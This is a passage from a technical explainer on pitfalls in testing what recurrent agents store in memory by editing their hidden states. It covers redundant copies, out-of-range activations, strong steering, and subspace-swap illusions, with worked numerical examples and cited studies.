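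A circuit that can do a task on its own may not be the one the full network relies on. Sobotka found that applying the circuits to undertrained versions of the agent improved their performance, so choosing which parameters to keep can add ability that a network didn't show before. Switching off the circuit and leaving the rest of the network running would help test whether the full network relies on it. If the agent still remembered, the full network must have another way to do the task.

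The edits also changed the network's parameters, so they show that researchers can alter how the agent generally uses memory. To test what the agent is seeking at a particular moment, researchers would have to edit its hidden state at that moment.

### Redundant copies

Silencing a code that the agent uses may not change its behavior if the network has a second copy. Suppose units A and B both encode the goal as +1 for right and −1 for left, and the agent turns right if A + B is positive and left if it is negative. When the goal is on the right, the sum is 2. Silencing A reduces it to 1, so the agent still turns right. Reversing A alone makes the sum 0, which favors neither turn. Reversing both units makes it −2, and the agent turns left.

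Measuring the probability of each action can reveal an effect of silencing even when the agent still chooses the same turn. If the probability of turning right is $1/(1 + e^{-(A+B)})$, silencing A lowers it from 0.88 to 0.73. Even this measure would miss a backup that becomes active only when the first copy fails.

The Sokoban agent has such redundancy, with between three and six channels for box pushes in each direction. Redundancy may also explain a result in *STAGE* (2026), a study of robot models that follow instructions. *STAGE* decoded the target from the hidden states of the model OpenVLA, then swapped hidden states at one layer between paired prompts that differed in the target. Only 37% of the swaps, across 100 pairs, moved the action towards the one for the new target. On average, the edited actions were slightly further from the new target's action (1.34) than the unedited ones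 were (1.29). *STAGE* explicitly does not treat this as proof that the model ignores the information. The layers before and after the edited one may also carry the target, and a single swap leaves some of those copies in place.

### States outside the normal range

Editing a hidden state can also make unused information look important. If a unit's activation always lies between 0.6 and 0.9, setting it to zero gives the network a value it has never processed. The agent may then fail even if the unit held no information the agent needed.

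This problem can be large. When Wang and colleagues repeatedly reset the key-searching agent's summary to its starting value, performance fell. On a card-counting task, the agent with its summary reset did much worse than an agent trained without one. Both had the same recent observations, so the loss of information can't explain the difference. An agent that has learned to rely on its memory may act poorly without it, so the drop overstates how much useful information the summary held.

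Strong steering causes a similar problem. In the Sokoban experiments on difficult levels, large edits could make the agent act randomly, while small ones often had no effect. The reported results use the best of a range of strengths. This is a reasonable way to test whether control is possible, but it may favour edits that override the network's usual computation.

Replacing a unit's value with its value from another episode keeps that unit within its normal range, but the combination of units may still be unusual. For example, the edited memory could combine the position from one episode with the surrounding walls from another. Researchers can compare the edited state with the nearest ordinary states, and make random edits of the same size to see how much harm the disturbance alone causes. They should also check that decoders for other variables give the same outputs as before the edit.

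### Swaps that activate an idle pathway

An edit can produce exactly the predicted behaviour even if the network doesn't normally use the edited direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) describes how this can happen when researchers swap only the part of the activity that lies along a chosen direction. The direction may combine a component that tracks the variable but doesn't affect the output with a dormant component. The dormant component hardly varies in normal use, but it can change the output if the swap pushes it to an unusual value.

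Consider a hidden state with three units. The first holds the goal, but nothing reads it. The second is always zero in ordinary episodes. The third also holds the goal, and the agent uses it. The agent turns right if

$$3h_2 + h_3 > 0$$

With a goal on the left, the state is (−1, 0, −1), the sum is −1 and the agent turns left. With a goal on the right, the state is (1, 0, 1) and it turns right. Now suppose a researcher chooses the direction $u = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ and swaps the component along it from a right-goal donor into a left-goal recipient:

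$$h' = h_{\text{left}} + \big(u \cdot h_{\text{right}} - u \cdot h_{\text{left}}\big)\,u = (0, 1, -1)$$

The sum is now 3 − 1 = 2, and the agent turns right. The goal is perfectly decodable along $u$, and the swap redirects the agent as predicted. But the agent never uses the first unit, and the second unit never encodes the goal in an ordinary episode. The swap used the difference in the first unit to activate the second, and it did not change the code that the agent uses.

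Makelov and colleagues expect weakly active directions to be common when the activity has many dimensions. They also show that swapping several directions doesn't solve the problem, because a larger set can contain the same misleading pair. The risk is probably greatest when researchers search for the direction with the largest effect, because this search can select dormant pathways as well as real ones.

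Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions by this definition. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The example shows why the definition needs care. Swapping along $(1, 0, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ would change the state to (1, 0, 1), an ordinary state for a goal on the right. Half of this direction also lies along a unit that nothing reads, but the other half lies along the code the agent uses.

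In the genuine case, but not the misleading one, the part of the direction that affects behaviour also follows the goal in unedited episodes. Researchers can check this by splitting the direction into the part that affects later computation and the part that doesn't, then swapping each separately. Swapping the first part alone redirects the agent in the genuine case, while neither swap does so in the misleading case. Researchers must run a recurrent network forward after each swap, because a component that has no effect on the policy head's current output may still change the memory and, through it, an action several steps later.
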